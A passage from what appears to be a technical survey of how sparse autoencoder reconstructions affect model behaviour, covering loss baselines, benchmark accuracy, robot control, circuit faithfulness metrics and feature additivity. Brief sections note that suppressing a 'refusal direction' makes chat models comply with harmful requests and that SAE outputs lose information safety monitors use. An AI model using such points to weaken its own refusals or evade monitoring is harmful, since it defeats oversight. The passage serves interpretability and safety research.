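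The choice of models and test text could also explain part of the gain. As the earlier derivation showed, substitution can lower the expected loss only where the model's predictions about the text are systematically wrong. *ScopeSAE* tests four chat models, all trained to write helpful replies, on ordinary web pages. Chat training could easily have left these models with tendencies that raise their loss on web text, and removing some of those tendencies would lower it.

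This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the same model and the same kind of text raised the loss at all 16 layers. But it may be a necessary part, and *ScopeSAE* reports no results for a model without chat training. The gain also ranged from 0.12 nats for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.15 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. An improvement of 1.15 nats more than triples the geometric mean probability of the correct token. A model that was working normally on this text seems very unlikely to gain that much from losing part of its activations.

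The baseline for the main model also looks odd. A loss of 3.78 nats with ScopeSAE implies about 3.98 without it. Chen and colleagues measured about 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B with an SAE inserted, although on different text and apparently without chat training. The changes in loss for right and wrong guesses also average to −0.197 nats only if the model's top guess was right about 59% of the time. If its loss was around 1 nat on those tokens, it must have averaged about 8 nats on the rest to reach 3.98 overall, which would make it extremely overconfident. The figures may come from different test sets, but someone should check the baseline before treating −0.20 nats as an improvement on a model that was working properly.

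Three experiments that need fairly little compute would help explain ScopeSAE's gain. Running it on versions of these models without chat training would show how much of the gain depends on that training. Testing it on text the model wrote itself would check the measurements, because the earlier derivation implies that the gain should disappear there. Researchers could also multiply all the original model's logits by a single number, chosen on separate text to minimise the loss. If that also lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, ScopeSAE's improvement might just be a change in the model's confidence.

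## Tests of particular behaviours with the reconstruction in place

A model running on an SAE's reconstructions may predict text as badly as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. One participant in an online discussion argued that this comparison matters only to people who want the altered model to perform comparably to the original on every kind of text. Many researchers want something narrower, such as an explanation of one task or a way to detect when a model is lying. They can run the model on the reconstructions and check whether it still shows the behaviour they care about.

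The average shift in a model's output distribution can be small when its behaviour changes and large when it doesn't. Suppose a model always writes its most likely token. If substituting the reconstruction changes the top two probabilities from 0.41 and 0.40 to 0.40 and 0.41, the model writes a different token, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. If the substitution instead lowers the top token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 and scales up the others in proportion, the model writes the same token, although the KL divergence is about 0.41 nats.

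### Language benchmarks

In 2024, Anders and Bloom tested GPT-2 small on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Without an SAE, the model got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. They then replaced the residual stream with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. Accuracy hardly changed at the early layers but fell appreciably at the late ones. The loss only roughly tracked these changes. Reconstructions at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower with the reconstruction at layer 11.

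The loss was even less useful for predicting individual answers. Anders and Bloom sorted the questions into four groups by whether the model was right before and after substitution. The CE increase and the squared error each had roughly the same distribution in every group. They had averaged both measures over the passage, while the answer depends on the prediction at the end.

Some answers became right even though the correct word became less likely. This can happen if the model initially gives a wrong word a probability of 0.30 and the correct one 0.25, and substituting the reconstruction changes these to 0.10 and 0.20. The correct word is then more likely than the wrong one, although the loss on it has risen by 0.22 nats.

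The damage was much worse on long texts. Anders and Bloom tested these SAEs, which were trained on 128-token passages, on passages of 1,024 tokens. The CE increase followed a reasonable trend up to about the training length and then rose steeply, especially at the early layers, so tests on short passages alone would not have shown the problem.

A researcher commenting on the results worried that SAEs would be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where people most want to detect a model misbehaving. Another commenter replied that unusual behaviour doesn't have to involve unusual activations. For example, a model might deceive a user with the same features it uses to write fiction, and an SAE might reconstruct those features well. Neither commenter had a case of real deception to test, so the disagreement was left unresolved.

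Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench out of the same dissatisfaction with average measures. They complain that most earlier work judged SAEs by proxies with unclear practical relevance, and their benchmark scores each SAE on eight measures. Chen and colleagues reported MMLU scores with an SAE in place, but for models adapted to their SAEs, so the scores are weak evidence of how an unadapted model would do.

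### Robot arms that run on reconstructions

Failures are easy to recognise in robot tasks such as putting an object in a basket. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained more than 520 TopK SAEs with 64 active features and ran simulated robots with the reconstructions in place.

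Their most detailed comparison used π0.5, a model with about three billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The part of the model that controls movement processes 50 action tokens at a time. A per-token SAE reconstructs the activation at each of the 50 positions separately. An averaged SAE reconstructs the mean of the 50 activations and puts the same vector at every position. Grant and colleagues inserted each kind of SAE at each of 18 layers and ran 20 attempts per layer on a set of pick-and-place tasks:

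| Activations at the chosen layer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% |
| Per-token reconstructions | 83.6% |
| Averaged reconstructions | 8.9% |

The success rate with per-token reconstructions ranged from 55% to 100% across layers. The rate for a single layer is based on only 20 attempts and can easily be off by ten percentage points, but the average over all 18 layers is much more reliable. On a harder set of tasks, 1,748 of 2,500 attempts succeeded with the per-token SAEs, and nine succeeded with the averaged SAEs.

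The averaged SAEs looked excellent by the usual measure of reconstruction, leaving at most 5% of the variance unexplained. Grant and colleagues presumably measured this against the averages the SAEs were trained on. They attribute the failures to averaging, which removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. An SAE can therefore reproduce the average perfectly and still lose all of those differences.

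Reconstruction error was also a poor guide when every SAE worked token by token. These are averages across layers for five models:

| Model | Normal success | With per-token SAE | Unexplained share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 1.8% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 1.0% |

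OpenVLA-OFT's SAEs left nine times as much variance unexplained as X-VLA's, but with the reconstructions in place, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by 15 percentage points and X-VLA's fell by 45. The models differ in design, so we can't conclude that smaller reconstruction errors cause larger drops in success. But someone who set an acceptable reconstruction error from OpenVLA-OFT's results would have wrongly expected X-VLA to do well.

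How a model turns its outputs into movements can matter more than the size of the reconstruction error. The original OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into 256 bins and picks the most likely bin. Its SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but the robot failed every attempt when Grant and colleagues inserted them at any layer except the last. They argue that a small error can change which bin the model picks, and that errors build up because the model chooses seven tokens in sequence. If each choice had a 90% chance of staying the same, all seven would stay the same only 48% of the time, and a task takes many such movements. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers instead, so a small error usually produces a slightly different movement.

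Allowing more active features removed most of the damage to π0.5. Grant and colleagues tried per-token SAEs with 32 and 128 active features at two layers, on four sets of tasks. Added together, their results show that the robot succeeded in 109 of 240 attempts with 32 features, compared with 210 in the matching runs without an SAE. With 128 features it succeeded in 205 of 240, compared with 206 without an SAE.

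A robot may still succeed at a task when the reconstruction has lost something that matters. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts with no instruction, because the scene made the task obvious. When researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A reconstruction that dropped the instruction might therefore pass a test of success on these tasks.

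Grant and colleagues tested the instruction separately by replacing it with filler words, then adding the difference between the activations under the real instruction and under the filler. In the language layers of GR00T N1.5, this restored the chosen task in 94 of 100 attempts at one layer and 93 at another. Passing the signal through a per-token SAE reduced these numbers to 66 and 88, and an averaged SAE reduced them to 4 and 10, about the same as for a random direction. This test is much more informative about instructions than the success rate, because the robot can't rely on the scene alone to choose its goal.

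### Refusals on harmful requests

Training on ordinary text does very little to make an SAE preserve a chat model's refusals. These depend heavily on a single direction in the activations, called the refusal direction, and suppressing it makes the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 2024, researchers found that an SAE trained on general web text reconstructed this direction poorly, and that training on conversations improved the reconstruction.

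This is unsurprising given the standard training loss. Suppose the refusal direction is strongly active at one web token in 10,000, where it accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length. Reproducing it perfectly would reduce the average squared error by only 0.001% of the average squared length of the activations. An SAE that leaves 10% or 20% of the squared length unexplained could reduce its loss more by using its dictionary for almost any other feature.

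Researchers can also train probes to detect harmful requests and compare how well they work on SAE outputs and on the original activations. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes did worse on the SAE outputs in tests of this kind, which is evidence that the SAEs had lost information a monitor could use.

To find out whether a model still refuses harmful requests, researchers have to give it such requests with the reconstruction in place and count the refusals. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A probe can't replace this test. If the reconstruction halved the strength of the refusal direction, a probe trained on reconstructions could still detect harmful requests by using a lower threshold. But the later layers aren't retrained on reconstructions, so the model might comply with many of those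 requests.

### Circuits that keep the error

A circuit is the set of parts inside a model that together produce some behaviour. Researchers who build circuits from SAE features usually need features from several layers, but putting several reconstructions into a model at once can badly damage its predictions. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues, in their work on sparse feature circuits, and Anthropic, in its 2025 work on circuit tracing, add the reconstruction error $e$ back to $\hat{x}$ as a separate part of the circuit. The model then gives exactly its original output as long as nobody changes anything.

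The error term lets a researcher study one feature without first degrading the model's behaviour. To delete feature $i$, with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the researcher changes the activation $x$ to $x - f_i d_i$. Grant and colleagues delete features this way because it changes only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs.

The cup of tea example shows the advantage of including the error term. The original model gives coffee a log probability 0.92 higher than cocoa, but with the reconstruction alone, cocoa is ahead by the same amount. Deleting a breakfast feature from that reconstruction would therefore tell us little about why the original model favoured coffee. With the error term included, coffee starts 0.92 ahead. If deleting the feature lowers that gap to 0.40, the feature was responsible for 0.52 of it in that context. The rest could come from other features or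 from the error.

The disadvantage is that the error terms guarantee an exact match, however poor the SAE is. If an SAE reconstructed every activation as zero, the error term would equal the whole activation, and the model would still give exactly its original output. Researchers therefore need to report how the model performs without the error terms. Anthropic did this for a model in which cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs, replaced all the MLP layers. Its output matched the original model's in only about half of cases. Replacing every MLP layer is a much more demanding test than inserting one SAE, but the result shows how much such a circuit depends on its error terms.

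The robot experiments include a striking example of success that doesn't come from the SAE. In a few single comparisons, Grant and colleagues stopped replacing the activation with the averaged reconstruction and added the SAE's edit to the original activation instead:

| Model | Replacing the activation | Adding to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% |
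| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% |

They write that the choice makes no difference to per-token SAEs. This makes sense if the edit adds the reconstruction of the average minus the average to each position. Each position then keeps its own deviation from the average, which the averaged SAE never represented. The robots recovered because the original activations supplied what the SAE had left out.

These figures also cast doubt on another of the paper's results. Across all layers, averaged SAEs reportedly gave mean success rates of 80.4% for X-VLA and 82.6% for GR00T. Grant and colleagues say these came from replacing the activation, but also that the two models tolerate averaging as long as the reconstruction is added back. The single comparisons, with success rates of 2% and 3%, fit the second statement better. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the high means are weak evidence that either model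 can run on averaged reconstructions alone.

Researchers can also test the error term by itself. One evaluation of SAEs on a single GPT-2 task tests whether the reconstructions are necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Ordinary substitution tests sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers can remove the reconstruction and leave the error. If the model can still do the task, the error contains enough information for it, and a circuit made only of features could be missing another way the model reaches the answer.

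### Doing the task well or doing it as the model does

Researchers who agree on a task can still disagree about what a faithful circuit should do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, and found that papers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the parts of the model that help it do the task, and the other is to find every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The benchmark scores methods on each goal separately.

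One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct answer is Mary. Each sentence is paired with an altered one, and the test replaces the activations of every part of the model outside the circuit with those from the altered sentence. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should still complete the original sentence as it usually does.

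Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of the correct answers to the two sentences. For a circuit $C$, the full model $N$ and an empty circuit $\varnothing$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

This score has the same form as loss recovered. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it gives the correct answer the same advantage as the full model does. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that lower the correct answer's logit.

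Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Writing $C_k$ for the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the strength of the circuit's preference for the correct answer, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how much that preference differs from the full model's in either direction, so its best value is 0.

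Suppose a model has three equally large parts, which change the logit difference by +4, −2 and +1. The full model has a difference of 3, and the empty circuit has 0. One method adds the helpful parts first, and the other adds the parts with the largest effects first:

| Method | One part | Two parts | All three | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful parts first | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
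| Largest effects first | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Adding the helpful parts first gives the better CPR, because the two-part circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Adding the parts with the largest effects first gives the better CMD, because it includes the part that works against the correct answer. Someone trying to build a better model might use the first method, but would need the second to explain why the model doesn't favour Mary more strongly.

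*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on this benchmark, gives similar advice. It suggests CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The same choice arises for SAEs. ScopeSAE's reconstructions improved performance, as measured by the loss, but greatly increased the KL divergence from the original model's outputs.

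CMD measures closeness much more narrowly than KL divergence, because it compares only two answers. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.60 and John 0.03, and the circuit gives them 0.02 and 0.001. Mary is still 20 times as likely as John, so $f$ is 1. But with only the circuit, the model would almost always write something other than these two names, and the KL divergence is about 1.8 nats if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. This circuit explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it writes a name at all.

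These tests also require a model that can do the task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the name sentences right but no more than 10% on any of the benchmark's other tasks. Much of the evidence about reconstruction error comes from GPT-2 small, but researchers can't use it to test how an SAE affects abilities the model lacks.

The benchmark's second part, which includes SAEs directly, tests whether a method can find features that stand for a particular variable in a task and use them to change the model's behaviour in the expected way. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better for this than the raw entries of the activation. A method trained with supervision to find the chosen variable did best. That supervision is an advantage over an SAE, which learns its features before anyone chooses a variable. The comparison with raw entries is more worrying, because they had no such advantage.

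### Whether the effects of features add up

Explanations built from SAE features often assume that the effects of individual features add up. The decoder adds features to make the reconstruction, but the later layers aren't linear, so two features together can have a very different effect than their separate effects would suggest. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026) measured how often this happens.

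For each text, they took the 16 most active features at one position, removed different subsets of them and recorded how a chosen behaviour changed. Everything else in the activation stayed fixed, including the reconstruction error. They used 256 of these subsets to estimate each feature's effect, then predicted the behaviour for 128 others by adding up the effects. Their measure, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum of individual effects can't explain.

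Suppose a breakfast feature and a hot-drink feature each raise a score for "coffee" by 0.1 when the other is absent, but together they raise it by 0.9. The scores for the four possible subsets of these features are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The best sum of individual effects leaves 23% of the variance in these scores unexplained, and this would be true even for an SAE that had both features and no reconstruction error.

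Adding up the effects of individual features worked well for most simple behaviours. Ma and colleagues tested six, including subject–verb agreement and the task with Mary and John, on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They ranked the subsets of features by predicted and actual behaviour, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.978. Including the effects of pairs of features raised it to 0.996.

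SAE features also did better than arbitrary directions. Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into new directions that spanned the same space and had the same total. The original features left less variation unexplained in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the features typically left 2.2% unexplained, compared with 12.0% for the rotated directions. This is good evidence that the features are useful units for describing these behaviours, regardless of the quality of the full reconstruction.

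The effects of adding features to a model were much harder to predict than the effects of removing active ones. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published SAE directions to Llama-3.1 8B while it answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation in its responses unexplained, and including the effects of pairs still left 39%. Features that each help on their own could therefore easily fail to help when combined.

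To see whether better reconstructions make feature effects easier to combine, Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B. They measured two kinds of mistake made by adding up individual effects. A sign error means predicting that removing a group of features will raise the measured behaviour when it lowers it, or the reverse. Selection regret measures how far the subset predicted to be best falls short of the one that really is. These are the correlations with each kind of mistake, over 1,800 combinations of text and SAE for each behaviour:

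| Correlation between | Copying | Subject–verb agreement | Mary and John task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance and sign errors | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| Unexplained variance and regret | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ and sign errors | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ and regret | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

The correlations between reconstruction and the mistakes in these predictions are all close to zero, and the largest has the opposite sign from what we would expect if better reconstruction made the predictions more accurate. Reconstruction quality is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the effects of these features will add up.

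However, the experiment kept the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so the error couldn't do the damage it does under substitution. The result therefore doesn't suggest that researchers can ignore reconstruction error when they want to run a model on its features alone. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ unsurprisingly did better, since it measures how badly a sum of individual effects fits the behaviour, and both kinds of mistake come from using such a sum.

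Redundancy is a common reason that the effects of deleting single features mislead. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the model write "coffee". Deleting one does nothing because the other remains, so if we added up the two effects, we would wrongly predict that deleting both also does nothing. Grant and colleagues found that deleting a single feature had no effect on the robot's success in 28% to 92% of the cases they tried, depending on the model, which they attribute to redundancy.

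How redundant an SAE's features are may depend on its training. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single word. This lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of the 208 SAE-layer combinations tested. With one family of SAEs, the word almost always recovered to near its previous rank, but deleting features from two other families had more lasting effects. A researcher who concludes that a feature is unnecessary after testing one SAE might therefore reach a different conclusion with another.

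All these tests require someone to choose the behaviour in advance. Researchers checked refusals because they already knew that refusals mattered, and Grant and colleagues tested the instruction separately after noticing that robots could succeed without it. An SAE could pass every test and still drop a hidden trigger that nobody had looked for. Measures of the whole output distribution can help researchers choose, because they can find the positions where substitution changes the predictions most, read the text there and write a test for whatever behaviour they find.
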